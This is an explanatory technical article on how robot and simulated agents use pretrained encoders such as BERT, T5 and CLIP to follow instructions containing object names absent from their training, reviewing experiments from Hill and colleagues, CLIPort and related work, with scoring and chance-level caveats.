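# How agents and reward models use pretrained text and image-text encoders to handle object names absent from their training

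## What happens when an agent meets a word it was not trained on

A language-conditioned agent carries out written instructions using its view of the world. It may be a robot arm told to "put the mug on the tray" or a simulated agent in a virtual room. Training instructions for such agents often come from templates with one fixed name per object, but people also use other names. In a simulated room of everyday objects, Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020), in *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*, counted 82 distinct words in the template instructions and 557 in the phrases that human annotators wrote for the same objects. An unseen name is an object word that does not appear in the training instructions.

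An agent selects actions using its policy, π(a | o, g), which gives the probability of taking action a given an observation o (usually camera images) and an instruction g. In reinforcement learning, the policy improves by trial and error. The agent receives a numerical reward r_t at each step t, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum E[Σ γ^t r_t]. The discount factor γ is below 1, so early rewards count more than late ones. Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language*, call the setting language-conditional when the instruction is part of the task definition.

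In a simulator, a programmer can write a rule that gives the agent its reward, for example by checking whether the mug is on the tray, but such rules get harder to write as the language gets richer. A reward model r(o, g) replaces the rule with a network that scores how well an observation o satisfies an instruction g. In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained a reward model to output the probability that a state fulfils an instruction, and gave the agent a reward of 1 whenever that probability exceeded 0.5. The reward model learns what the instruction requires, and the policy uses the reward to learn how to do it. According to *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), most robot reward models now take a written goal and an image or video and return a single number.

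In the formal setup of *DexWAC* (2026), a robot-learning system, both the policy and the reward take the instruction as input, so an unseen name can cause errors in either. If the policy matches "cup" to the wrong object, the robot reaches for that object. A reward model with the same error gives reward for the wrong object, and any policy trained on that reward learns the mistake.

### From a word to a vector

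Networks compute with numbers, so a tokenizer first splits the instruction into tokens, and a table supplies a list of numbers (a vector, or embedding) for each one. Older systems used whole words as tokens. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) reports that translation models typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words, and these models could not handle words outside the list. The paper addressed this with byte pair encoding, which repeatedly merges neighbouring pieces of text, so that common words become single tokens and rare words are split into several. Any string can then be represented, but the fragments don't necessarily show how words are related in meaning. For example, "mug" and "cup" have no fragment in common.

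An encoder is a network that turns the tokens into one or more vectors that the rest of the system uses. Developers can pretrain it on large amounts of ordinary text, which gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. Luketina and colleagues give the example of "scorpion" and "spider", which both appear near "venomous" and "exoskeleton". Developers can then freeze the encoder's weights while they train the policy or reward model on top of it, or fine-tune them at the same time. Hill and colleagues froze the text model BERT because they expected the large number of updates in reinforcement learning to overfit it to the template language.

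### Why a vocabulary learned from scratch fails

Suppose instead that the embedding table starts with random numbers and is trained only on the agent's own task. Each update changes a token's vector according to how the training loss depends on it. If "cup" never occurs in a training instruction, the loss does not depend on its vector, so the gradient is zero and the vector keeps its initial random values.

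The input vector of a word absent from training can still change in two ways, both known from language models. First, many training procedures add weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) points out that the input vectors of untrained tokens then drift towards zero. Second, some language models use a single table of vectors for the words they read and the words they predict. Training then moves the vectors of unseen words because they are possible outputs, as *Training Dynamics of Large State-Transition Models* (2026) notes. This second effect does not apply to a policy that reads words and outputs only movements.

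An invented example with two-dimensional vectors shows the consequence. A mug and a toy train stand on a table. The policy represents the mug as (1, 0) and the train as (0, 1), and training has moved the vectors for the words "mug" and "train" to those same values. The policy scores each object by the dot product of its vector with the word's vector, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and reaches for the object with the higher score.

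| Word in the instruction | Vector | Score for the mug | Score for the train | Object chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "mug", trained | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | mug |
| "cup", from a pretrained encoder | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.9 | 0.3 | mug |
| "cup", random starting value | (-0.2, 0.4) | -0.2 | 0.4 | train |
| a rare word, poorly learned in pretraining | (0.50, 0.48) | 0.50 | 0.48 | mug, barely |

With the random vector for "cup", the agent chooses the train by a margin of 0.6, the same margin by which it chooses the mug with the pretrained vector. The scores therefore give no sign that the wrong choice is a guess. The rare word fails differently because its two scores are nearly equal, and a small change in phrasing or camera angle could reverse the choice. If weight decay had shrunk the random vector to (0, 0), both scores would be zero and the word would not affect the choice.

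A pretrained encoder's vectors do not start out in the same space as the policy's object vectors, so the policy has to learn a mapping between them, using only the words in its training instructions. "Cup", which is not among those words, works because the encoder places it close to "mug", which is, and a reasonably smooth mapping sends nearby inputs to nearby outputs. Fine-tuning the encoder is therefore risky, because it can change the encoder to suit "mug" while nothing in the training data keeps "cup" close to it.

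Hill and colleagues tested something close to the random case, using an agent whose tokens had fixed random vectors. In their reference task, the agent had to find and lift one of two objects, so choosing at random would succeed half the time. The agent reached 0.86 accuracy on the trained instructions but only 0.49 when synonyms replaced the nouns. An agent with a word-level encoder learned from scratch did somewhat better, reaching 0.91 on the trained instructions and 0.58 on synonyms. Developers face a similar problem when they add tokens to an already trained language model. *Token Distillation* (2025) reports that random starting vectors also do worse in that setting than vectors built from existing words.

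### A new name, a new object and an invented word

Evaluations of "unseen words" group together tests that place quite different demands on the system. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to separate them by what changes relative to a trained task: the image, the instruction or the correct behaviour.

When an agent was trained on the word "mug" and a user says "cup", only the instruction changes. The object looks the same as it did in training, and the arm should move the same way. The system needs to link the new name to the old one, and a text encoder can provide that link even if it has never processed an image.

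When a user asks for a zucchini and the training covered only carrots, the picture, the word and the grasp are all new. A word-to-word link is not enough to handle this. Suppose the invented example also has a kettle on the table. A text encoder might place "kettle" at (0.8, 0.1), near "mug", because people mention both when writing about kitchens. The policy's visual network was never trained on kettles and happens to output (0.1, -0.3) for this one. The kettle then scores 0.05 and the mug 0.8, so the arm goes to the mug. The system lacks a word-to-image link, a connection between the word and what kettles look like. A better text encoder would not help, because the vector for "kettle" is already sensible.

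That link has to come from data that pair words with images. An early attempt, *Zero-Shot Learning Through Cross-Modal Transfer* (2013), mapped pictures into a 50-dimensional space of word vectors, training on some classes and withholding others. Pictures of the trained classes clustered around their own names, but pictures of the withheld classes, cats and trucks in the paper's illustration, landed near similar trained classes rather than their own names. This is the same problem as in the kettle example, but starting from the image.

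Vectors trained only on text carry some information about the senses. In *Words that make SENSE*, Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026) used such vectors to predict human ratings of how strongly a word evokes sight, touch, taste and other senses. The mean squared error was about 0.016, compared with 0.028 for always guessing the average. Vision and hearing had the largest errors. Even when a language space and a vision space have similar structures, they still need to be aligned. *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2023) found that a linear map can align them for concrete nouns, but the map was learned from labelled word-image pairs, and the unsupervised methods tested did not find it. CLIP-style encoders learn from images with matching captions, so pretraining already aligns their text and image vectors.

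An invented word such as "dax" serves as a control. If the arm picks up the mug as readily for "dax" as for "cup", the meaning of "cup" did not guide it. *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (Kurihara and Sunamoto, 2026) uses this control in scenes with two bowls, where a landmark word identifies which bowl to take. It counts a policy as using a synonym's meaning only if the arm goes to the bowl the synonym identifies, rarely goes there when an invented word replaces the synonym, and goes to the other bowl when given a synonym of the other landmark.

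Nonce words are not entirely meaningless to a model, though. BERT builds a vector for a nonce word from its fragments, and Gupta and colleagues found that sensory ratings predicted from such vectors correlated with the choices of 281 students for 6 of 11 senses and body parts. A single nonce word may therefore be biased towards one object by chance, so it is safer to try several. Using nonce words as a control is also different from teaching them to a model. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) gives the model a picture of a novel object with its made-up name, then tests how far the model extends that name to altered versions of the object.

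### Unseen by which training data

Whether a word is "unseen" depends on which training data is meant. Kurihara and Sunamoto count a synonym as new if it is absent from the policy's training instructions, whether or not the pretraining data contained it. By that definition, "cup" can be new to the policy but familiar to the encoder, and pretraining can help most in such cases. It can help less when the encoder itself rarely encountered the word, as with the near-tie in the table. Rarity is a matter of degree. In the open language model OLMo, Land and Bartolo found that simple measurements on a token's vector tracked how often the token had occurred in training, across ten orders of magnitude.

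Robot policies often go through an intermediate stage of training on large collections of robot data before they are trained on the task at hand. In *From Intention to Execution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) could not check which objects appeared in the proprietary data used to train one of their policies, so they counted an object as new if it was absent from the final training dataset. Some of these objects may therefore have appeared in that policy's earlier training.

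An "unseen instruction" can also be only a new combination of familiar terms, with no unseen name in it. Bahdanau and colleagues withheld a tenth of their 990 instructions from training and saw no loss of performance on them, but those instructions recombined colours, shapes and relations that had appeared in training.

### Scoring the right thing

An accuracy score means little without the chance level, which is the score expected from an agent that ignores the word. With two candidate objects, chance is 0.50. Over 1,000 episodes, the standard error from sampling is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1000), about 0.016, so the 0.49 above is indistinguishable from guessing. Over 50 episodes, it is about 0.07, so a score of 0.60 could easily be luck. In *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?*, Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues (2026) allow a margin for this noise around chance in their two-choice test, in which a robot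 places a cube on one of two pictures. They treat scores within the margin as showing no reliable usable knowledge. A score clearly below the margin points to another fault, such as a consistent preference for the wrong picture or cubes that land on neither.

The score expected by chance also depends on which word changes. In the second task of Hill and colleagues, the agent had to put one of three movable objects on a bed or a tray, so a random placement succeeds 1/6 of the time (0.17). If only the movable object's name is new, an agent that still reads the destination and guesses the object should score 1/3. The agent with random vectors scored well above that, at 0.59. Each random vector, once drawn, biases the agent the same way in every episode. With only ten movable objects, these biases need not average out to chance, and a few lucky draws could raise the average considerably. Synonyms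 that share fragments with trained names might do the same.

Choosing the right object and finishing the task need separate scores. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) observes that the usual success rate on the robot benchmark LIBERO combines language, perception and action in one number. Fang and colleagues instead recorded whether the gripper came near the correct object, whether it grasped the object, and whether it completed the task. The robot model π0, fine-tuned on their robot data, averaged 84.5%, 54.4% and 30.4% on these three measures. On the original tasks, which contained nothing new, it approached the correct object in 99.0% of episodes but completed the task in only 47.6%. Someone who saw only the success rate would attribute much of the failure to misunderstood words.

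The distance that counts as near also matters. Kurihara and Sunamoto set the limit at 10 cm. When given nonce words, the gripper came within 15 cm of one of the bowls in about half the episodes without making a real choice.

Much of the recent evidence comes from policies that learned from demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning. Vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are image-and-text models trained to output robot actions, mostly learn by imitating recorded robot behaviour. A word absent from training receives no training signal under either method, but the methods differ in how much they force the policy to use words at all. Hill and colleagues drew two objects at random in every episode and named one, so a policy that ignored the noun could not beat 0.50. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Encoded but Not in Control* that many demonstration datasets always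 pair the same scene with the same target, so a policy can identify the target from the picture alone. When they replaced the object names in one LIBERO suite with random nouns, the VLA π0.5 still succeeded in 96.6% of episodes, against 98.2% with the original instructions. A policy could therefore succeed with a synonym in that suite regardless of the synonym's vector.

A fair test therefore needs a scene with more than one possible target, and it helps to move the objects as well. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the positions of the named object and another object, then recorded where the gripper first closed. π0.5 reached the named object in 42 of 200 episodes. It usually went to the spot where that object had stood in training, so the name did affect the arm, but mostly as a cue for a learned location.

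## From word vectors to BERT: new names for familiar objects

In 2017, agents in simulated 3D worlds learned words from scratch while learning to see and move. In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, Hermann, Hill and colleagues (2017) placed an agent in a room with two objects and gave it a one-word instruction. The agent received a reward of 1 for selecting the right object and −1 for selecting the wrong one. The vocabulary had 59 words for shapes, colours, patterns, relative sizes and shades. The agent learned nothing from reward alone, even after millions of episodes, probably because it received a reward only when it selected an object. It learned the words once Hermann and colleagues added prediction tasks, such as predicting the next camera image or predicting the instruction from the current image, which gave it something to learn from at every step.

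The agent could then use its words in new combinations. After training on single words and about 90% of the possible colour-shape pairs, it could follow instructions that used the remaining pairs. It learned "larger" and "smaller" on ten shapes and applied them almost perfectly to five others. But all these tests used words from training. An agent that already knew twenty shape words learned another twenty faster than a beginner did, but it still had to learn each one by practice.

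Bahdanau and colleagues used a reward model to learn what instructions mean, with the same restriction on vocabulary. They trained it on a fixed collection of instructions paired with finished scenes, labelled as successes, and on scenes the agent produced, labelled as failures. As the agent improved, more of its scenes were successes, and labelling them as failures made the reward model worse. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore kept only the quarter of the agent's scenes that the reward model scored lowest as failures. In a small grid world of coloured blocks, an agent trained on these rewards completed 99.5% of instructions such as putting a red circle above a blue square.

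Apart from the withheld word combinations described earlier, the tests of this system changed the environment rather than the words. When Bahdanau and colleagues made all red squares immovable, the agent's success on instructions about red squares fell from 98% to 52%. Further training with the frozen reward model raised it to 69.3%. They also asked for whole arrangements of blocks and judged the results by eye. The agent built the right arrangement in 92% of episodes with four blocks but only 24% with eight, when blocks of a second colour got in the way, an average of 58%. The main version of this system could not have handled an unseen noun, because its network had a separate set of trained values for each word and would have had none for a new one.

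### Borrowed sentence vectors

By 2019 some researchers were taking word meanings from models trained on text. *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a network that judges whether a description matches an agent's actions, and gives three options for encoding the description. The first started from random word vectors and learned everything on the task. The second used fixed GloVe vectors, which come from counts of how often words occur near each other in a large body of text, and learned only how to combine them. The third was InferSent, a pretrained encoder for whole sentences. Encoders with more built-in knowledge could adapt less to the task.

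Chan, Wu and colleagues (2019) ran an early synonym test in *ACTRCE*. Their agent could turn left, turn right or move forward in a room built from the shooter game Doom, and it followed instructions such as "Go to the green torch". When it reached the wrong object, an automatic teacher described that object, and the agent stored the episode as a success with the description as its instruction. The agent read instructions through InferLite, a frozen sentence encoder trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A small trainable layer reduced InferLite's output from 4,096 numbers to 256.

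In rooms with seven objects, the agent succeeded in 80% of episodes with its training instructions, and in 66% when Chan and colleagues replaced one word with a synonym. It succeeded in 62% when they made the same kind of change to instructions held out from training. An agent that walked to an object at random would succeed about 14% of the time.

It is hard to tell how much of this came from the meaning of nouns. Some synonyms replaced nouns ("lantern" for "torch", "cranium" for "skull"), but others replaced colours, sizes or the verb. Changing "Go to" to "Reach", or writing "the lime torch", keeps the target's original noun. Chan and colleagues ran the synonym test only with InferLite, so there is no score from an untrained encoder for comparison, and the averages come from just two training runs.

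InferLite's use of pretrained word vectors may even have lowered its success rate on familiar words. For two-part instructions such as "Go to the red torch and Go to the pillar", an encoder learned from scratch succeeded on 97% of the trained instructions and 83% of the held-out ones, while InferLite succeeded on 88% and 62%.

### A room of everyday objects

Hill and colleagues tested pretrained and untrained encoders on the same synonyms, a comparison that ACTRCE lacked. Their simulated room measured four metres by four and contained objects from ShapeNet, a public collection of 3D models. Each model has a tag from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, and they named each object with the first word in its group. They chose 80 names with at least 12 models each; "chair" had 167. The agent received images of 96 by 72 pixels and had 26 actions for moving, looking, gripping objects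 and turning them.

In the finding task, the instruction was always "Find a" followed by a name. The agent was given two objects and had to lift the named one more than a metre off the ground and keep it there for five time steps. Lifting the other one ended the episode without a reward. Training took about seven million episodes. The putting task, with instructions such as "Put a train on the bed", was harder to learn. Training for it took 30 million episodes and mixed in simpler tasks, such as putting an object near the tray.

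Hill and colleagues trained all the agents only on these templates, then tested them on new wording. For the synonym tests, English speakers supplied a replacement for each name, such as "cushion" for "pillow". For the natural references, 40 annotators each explored a room with one object in it and typed what they had found. This produced 30 to 40 descriptions per name, some of which contained typos or mistook the object for something else.

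BERT's developers had trained it on ordinary text to fill in hidden words. It splits text into fragments called WordPieces, from a vocabulary of about 30,000, and outputs a vector of 768 numbers for each one. The vector depends on the rest of the sentence, so "bat" gets different vectors in a sentence about caves and a sentence about baseball. Hill and colleagues compared several ways of using it, always with BERT's own weights frozen:

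- Mean pooling averages BERT's output vectors into a single vector, which goes to the agent's network.
- A self-attention layer, trained along with the agent, lets the fragments' vectors influence each other again before the averaging.
- A cross-modal attention layer is similar, but the outputs of the agent's visual network take part alongside the words.
- A context-free version skips most of BERT and uses only its input table, which has one fixed vector per fragment. A trained attention layer then combines these vectors.

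The baselines without pretraining used either fixed random vectors or a small encoder trained from scratch. One version of the encoder took whole words as input, and another took WordPieces.

Some agents also trained with typo noise, which gave each character a 1% chance of being replaced by one from a neighbouring key. "Put a train on the bed" has 17 letters, so about one copy in six would contain a typo.

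### Finding an object by another name

The agents' accuracy in the finding task was as follows.

| Encoder | Trained instructions | Synonyms | Natural references |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifting an object at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fixed random vectors | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| WordPieces, learned from scratch | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| WordPieces, learned from scratch, typo noise | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
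| Context-free vectors from BERT | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| BERT, mean pooling | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| BERT, self-attention | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| BERT, cross-modal attention | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| BERT, cross-modal attention, typo noise | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| People | – | – | 0.75 |

BERT with mean pooling did best on both kinds of new wording. On natural references it matched human testers, though their score is a rough estimate from five people over twenty episodes. People failed mostly because the descriptions were vague or the objects were hard to recognise, so even an agent that understood every word would probably score well below 1.

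The agent with context-free vectors scored 0.62 on synonyms, and the agent using BERT with mean pooling scored 0.77. Context explains only part of this gap, because the context-free agent also had a trained attention layer that the mean-pooling agent lacked. BERT with a trained self-attention layer is a closer match to the context-free agent, and it scored 0.70. This suggests that about half of the gap came from BERT's deeper layers and half from leaving out the extra trainable layer.

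The harm from extra layers also bears on the decision to freeze BERT. Hill and colleagues froze it for fear of overfitting, but they did not train a fine-tuned version to check. Adding a single trainable layer on the frozen encoder lowered the synonym score from 0.77 to 0.70, or to 0.68 with cross-modal attention, and they suggest overfitting as a possible reason. Training with typo noise raised the cross-modal agent's score to 0.74, even though the synonym test contains no typos. This fits that explanation, since noise makes it harder to rely on the exact strings in the templates.

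At least 22 of the 80 replacements in the synonym list are training names of other objects, so they are not unseen names. For example, the list swaps "mug" and "cup", "pen" and "pencil", and "monitor" and "screen". An agent that hasn't learned that "mug" and "cup" are related could still pass, because it learned what mugs look like and cups look much the same. A few other replacements are wrong, such as "flower" for a switch.

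A rough calculation shows how much the overlap could matter. If an agent handled those 22 words as well as its trained instructions, at about 0.9, and guessed on the other 58, it would score 0.61 without any knowledge of synonyms. The encoders learned from scratch without typo noise scored 0.57 and 0.58, so their small lead over chance need not mean that they had learned anything about synonyms. The agent with random vectors had the same help and still scored 0.49, so the overlap alone can't explain the results. BERT scored clearly higher, at 0.77. If it also scored about 0.9 on the 22 overlapping words, its accuracy on the truly new ones would be about 0.71.

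### Putting one object on another

In the putting task, every agent scored at least 0.97 on its trained instructions, so the differences below come from the new wording.

| Encoder | Synonym for the moved object | Synonym for the destination | Synonyms for both | Free human instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Placing an object at random | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Fixed random vectors | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
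| WordPieces, learned from scratch | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| WordPieces, learned from scratch, typo noise | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Context-free vectors from BERT | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| BERT, mean pooling | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| BERT, self-attention | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| BERT, cross-modal attention | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| BERT, cross-modal attention, typo noise | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
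| People | – | – | – | 0.69 |

When only the moved object had a new name, the score for BERT with mean pooling barely dropped, to 0.94. Most of the new names were close synonyms, such as "ship" for "boat" and "automobile" for "car".

Destinations scored lower, at 0.74. There were only two destinations, so the score depends heavily on a couple of word choices, including "box" for "tray". Many people would not call a tray a box, so the lower score may reflect a poor synonym more than any special difficulty with destinations.

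An agent that knew which object to move and guessed between the bed and the tray would score about 0.50 on the destination test. The agents without pretrained vectors scored between 0.09 and 0.36, so the unfamiliar word must have disrupted more than the choice of destination. The agents may have stopped recognising the object to be moved, or failed to put anything down in a valid place.

With both names replaced, BERT with mean pooling fell to 0.57. If the two replacements caused errors independently, the expected score would be 0.94 × 0.74, or 0.70, so the two new words together lowered the score more than their separate effects would suggest. One possible reason is that mean pooling gives the agent a single average over the sentence, and two new words move that average further from anything in training. The agent with cross-modal attention and typo noise scored 0.70, almost exactly the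 product of its scores on the separate replacements (0.88 × 0.79). The same agent without typo noise scored 0.47, so cross-modal attention alone does not explain this result.

### Spelling as against meaning

To collect the free instructions, Hill and colleagues showed annotators a red object and a white bed or tray, and asked them to tell someone to put the red thing on the white thing without mentioning colours. The annotators used 180 different words, compared with 19 in the templates. Their instructions included "Keep the cup in atub" and "Place a toyvehicle on the bed".

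On these instructions, BERT with mean pooling scored 0.49, while the WordPiece encoder trained from scratch with typo noise scored 0.56. Each score comes from 1,000 episodes, so the 0.07 gap is too large to be sampling noise between episodes, but the published scores don't include the spread across training runs.

The untrained encoder could cope with text that looked different from the templates, but it was worse at handling synonyms. It scored 0.36 when the moved object had a correctly spelled synonym, while BERT scored 0.94. Many free instructions still contain the trained nouns. "Move the train toy onto the bed" has both "train" and "bed", so an agent can succeed if the other words don't confuse it. BERT's vectors for "locomotive" and "train" are similar enough to be useful, but that helps little if a different verb, an extra word or a misspelling changes the sentence's average vector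 in a way the agent never encountered in training.

WordPieces help with spelling because a misspelled word can still contain familiar fragments. When trained without typo noise, the WordPiece encoder scored 0.42 on the free instructions, compared with 0.36 for the whole-word encoder. But typo noise also helped the whole-word encoder, even though it treats every misspelling as a separate word. Its score on natural references in the finding task rose from 0.61 to 0.70. So besides helping an agent recognise misspelled words, training with noise probably also teaches it to carry on when part of an instruction is unfamiliar.

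The best results on free instructions needed both BERT and typo noise. When Hill and colleagues added typos to the training instructions, the score of BERT with cross-modal attention rose from 0.43 to 0.70, about level with people at 0.69. For a developer, this means a good score on clean synonyms does not predict a good score on what users type. Adding typos is easy, and it made a larger difference here than the choice between BERT and an encoder learned from scratch.

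These results all concern new names for familiar objects. The experiment did not test objects outside the training categories. The agent had practised lifting pillows in many thousands of episodes before anyone asked it for a cushion, and BERT only had to represent "cushion" similarly to "pillow".

### Frozen text encoders since 2020

Some later work removed the need to recognise objects in images, which makes the link between words and objects easier to study. *Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan, 2021) introduced MESSENGER, a game on a 10 by 10 grid in which the agent has to collect a message from one character and take it to another while avoiding an enemy. Each character or object appears as a fixed symbol, and a short manual describes who has which role, for instance that the mage holds the message. The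 agent isn't told which symbol is the mage and has to work it out from rewards.

The EMMA agent reads the manual through a frozen BERT. Trained layers turn BERT's output for each description into a key vector k and a value vector v. EMMA uses the key to match the description to a symbol, and the value carries information such as the role. Each symbol has its own trained query vector q. EMMA computes the dot product of q with every key, divides by the square root of the vectors' dimension, and converts the results into weights that add up to 1. It then represents the symbol by the weighted average of the values. The method can still work for a name that never appeared in training, such as "sorcerer", if BERT's output leads to a key close to the one for "mage".

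Hanjie and colleagues tested this directly by filling new sentence templates with synonyms absent from training. In the second of the game's three stages, where the characters move around, EMMA's win rate fell from 85% with ordinary test manuals to 75% with these synonyms. A baseline that matched descriptions to symbols by counting which words had appeared with which symbols fell from 41% to 8.5%, because it had no counts for the new words. The comparison does not isolate the value of BERT, however, because the two systems also use different matching methods. EMMA also had an advantage over the agents of Hill and colleagues, because its training manuals already used several names for each thing, such as "airplane", "jet" and "airliner", which gave it practice in linking different words to one symbol.

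*Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (Nguyen and Lee, 2025) also uses MESSENGER, to test a system called LED-WM. A world model is a network that predicts what will happen next and the resulting reward, so a policy can train on predicted games. LED-WM encodes each sentence of the manual with a frozen T5, another pretrained text model, and matches sentences to symbols with attention, much as EMMA does.

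LED-WM won every test game in the first stage, where nothing moves, and 51.6% of those in the second. The test manuals contain synonyms and paraphrases, but the games also have new combinations of characters and new roles, so no score measures how well LED-WM handles synonyms alone. The ordinary test manuals are new descriptions from the same crowdsourced collection as the training manuals, so the names in them may have appeared in training.

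Most of LED-WM's shortfall in the regular second stage seems to come from unfamiliar movements rather than new wording. In a variant of that stage that also has new wording but keeps the movement patterns from training, it won 96.6% of games. In the third stage, where the agent has to tell apart characters with the same name by how they move, it won 35%.

Compared with EMMA on test games, LED-WM did better in the first and third stages, where EMMA won 85% and 10%, and worse in the second. (Nguyen and Lee list 95% for EMMA in the second stage, but in the original results that is its score on training games.)

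A pretrained text encoder was not enough by itself. Nguyen and Lee took the idea of encoding the manual with T5 from an earlier world model, Dynalang. They also retrained Dynalang, and it won almost no test games. They suspect this is because Dynalang has no explicit mechanism for matching each description to a symbol.

Frozen text encoders remain in use in 2026, although other researchers have made language models into the policy itself. The reward model in *Rewarding DINO* (2026) uses one to encode its goals. New paraphrases lowered its accuracy at ranking pairs of observations by only 0.002, but it had trained on several phrasings of its goals. *ALPS* (2026) compares image encoders for robots, and its policies for the LIBERO benchmark use a frozen BERT to encode instructions. There are only 40 instructions, so BERT's vectors may do little more than label the task. *ALPS* also retrained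 the policies with BERT replaced by the image encoder's paired text encoder, where there was one. These pairs included CLIP-style encoders, whose text vectors already correspond to images.

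## CLIP and objects the policy was never trained on

BERT learned from text alone, so it lacks the link between words and images that an agent needs to handle a new kind of object. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, provides that link with one encoder for images and one for text. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained both encoders on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They searched for 500,000 words and phrases, including every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each.

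### How CLIP links a word to a picture

CLIP learns by matching images to captions. In a batch of N pairs, the image encoder turns image i into a vector uᵢ and the text encoder turns caption j into a vector vⱼ, both scaled to length 1. Their dot product is then the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training minimises this loss:

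L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(uᵢ·vᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uᵢ·vⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(uᵢ·vᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ·vᵢ/τ) ) ]

The first fraction is the probability that CLIP assigns to the correct caption for image i, out of all N captions in the batch. The second is the probability it assigns to the correct image for caption i. Both rise when matching vectors move together and mismatched ones move apart. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so training pushed each caption's vector away from those of 32,767 wrong images. The temperature τ sets how much small differences in similarity affect these probabilities. Training also adjusts τ, which starts at 0.07 and never goes below 0.01.

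In the earlier example of a table with a mug, a toy train and an unfamiliar kettle, CLIP can help identify the kettle without using the robot's training. The system cuts the camera image into three crops, and CLIP's image encoder turns each into a vector. The text encoder does the same for "a photo of a kettle". Suppose the text has a cosine similarity of 0.27 with the kettle crop, 0.24 with the mug and 0.20 with the train. Dividing by a τ of 0.01 gives 27, 24 and 20. Taking exponentials and scaling them to add up to 1 gives the kettle 95%, the mug 5% and the train 0.1%.

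Radford and colleagues tested the reverse case, with one image and many candidate names. Given the 1,000 category names of ImageNet, a standard image collection, CLIP chose the right name for 76.2% of images without training on any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples.

CLIP produces one vector for a whole image, so a robot needs another method to divide the scene into regions. When CLIP's similarity scores for a list of object names are converted to percentages, they add up to 100 even if none of those objects is in the image. To detect that an object is missing, a system has to set a threshold on the raw similarity. That similarity can also serve as a reward, but it is less reliable for concepts that rarely appear in CLIP's training captions.

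### CLIP vectors inside a trained policy

The most direct way to use CLIP is to feed its vectors into a policy and train the rest of the network. *CLIPort* (Shridhar, Manuelli and Fox, 2021) does this for a robot arm that learns from demonstrations. The policy takes an overhead view of the table and outputs one point for picking up and another for putting down. Two networks process the view in parallel. One starts from random weights and uses colour and depth to learn precise positions. The other starts with CLIP's frozen image encoder, followed by trained layers that multiply the image features at each position, element by element, by a vector derived from CLIP's encoding of the instruction. CLIP's similarity score is a sum of the same kind of products, so this step can use the match between text and image while preserving information about location.

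In one simulated task, the arm packs named household objects into a box in the order given. To test new objects, Shridhar and colleagues trained the policy on 37 objects and tested it on 19 others. For the familiar condition, they trained and tested it on all 56. The score, out of 100, is the share of the requested objects, by volume, that reach the box at the right step. These are the results after 1,000 demonstrations:

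| Policy | Familiar objects | New objects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores the instruction | 46.3 | 37.3 |
| BERT with an image encoder trained on ImageNet | 94.0 | 56.1 |
| CLIP without the depth network | 95.8 | 57.8 |
| CLIPort | 96.2 | 71.9 |

CLIPort scored 16 points higher on new objects than a version that used BERT as its text encoder instead of CLIP, though the two scored about the same on familiar objects. This is expected if BERT lacks CLIP's link between words and images. But the BERT version still scored 19 points higher than a policy that ignored the instruction, perhaps because 37 objects are enough to learn a rough mapping between BERT's vectors and image features. A version with CLIP but no depth network did no better than the BERT version, so CLIPort's lead cannot come from the word-to-image link alone.

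The results for colours are worse. When the arm had to put blocks of one colour into bowls of another, CLIPort scored 100 with its training colours and 25.0 with new ones such as pink and orange. A policy that ignored the instruction scored 18.7 on the new colours. Pink things are common in captions, so CLIP's vector for "pink" is unlikely to be the problem. Shridhar and colleagues think the trained layers need at least a few examples of a new word before they can use its vector. More demonstrations with the training colours did not help, since CLIPort scored 37.3 on the new colours after 100 demonstrations and 25.0 after more.

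In *Simple but Effective*, Khandelwal, Weihs and colleagues (2021) tried a similar design with reinforcement learning. Their agent, EmbCLIP, searches simulated homes for a named object and succeeds if it stops within a metre of the object while it is in view. Both CLIP encoders stay frozen, and training updates only a small recurrent network and its output layers. After 60 million training steps with eight object names, the agent found those objects in 17.0% of episodes in new homes. When searching for four objects held out of training, it succeeded in 8.1% of episodes, compared with 2% for an agent moving at random.

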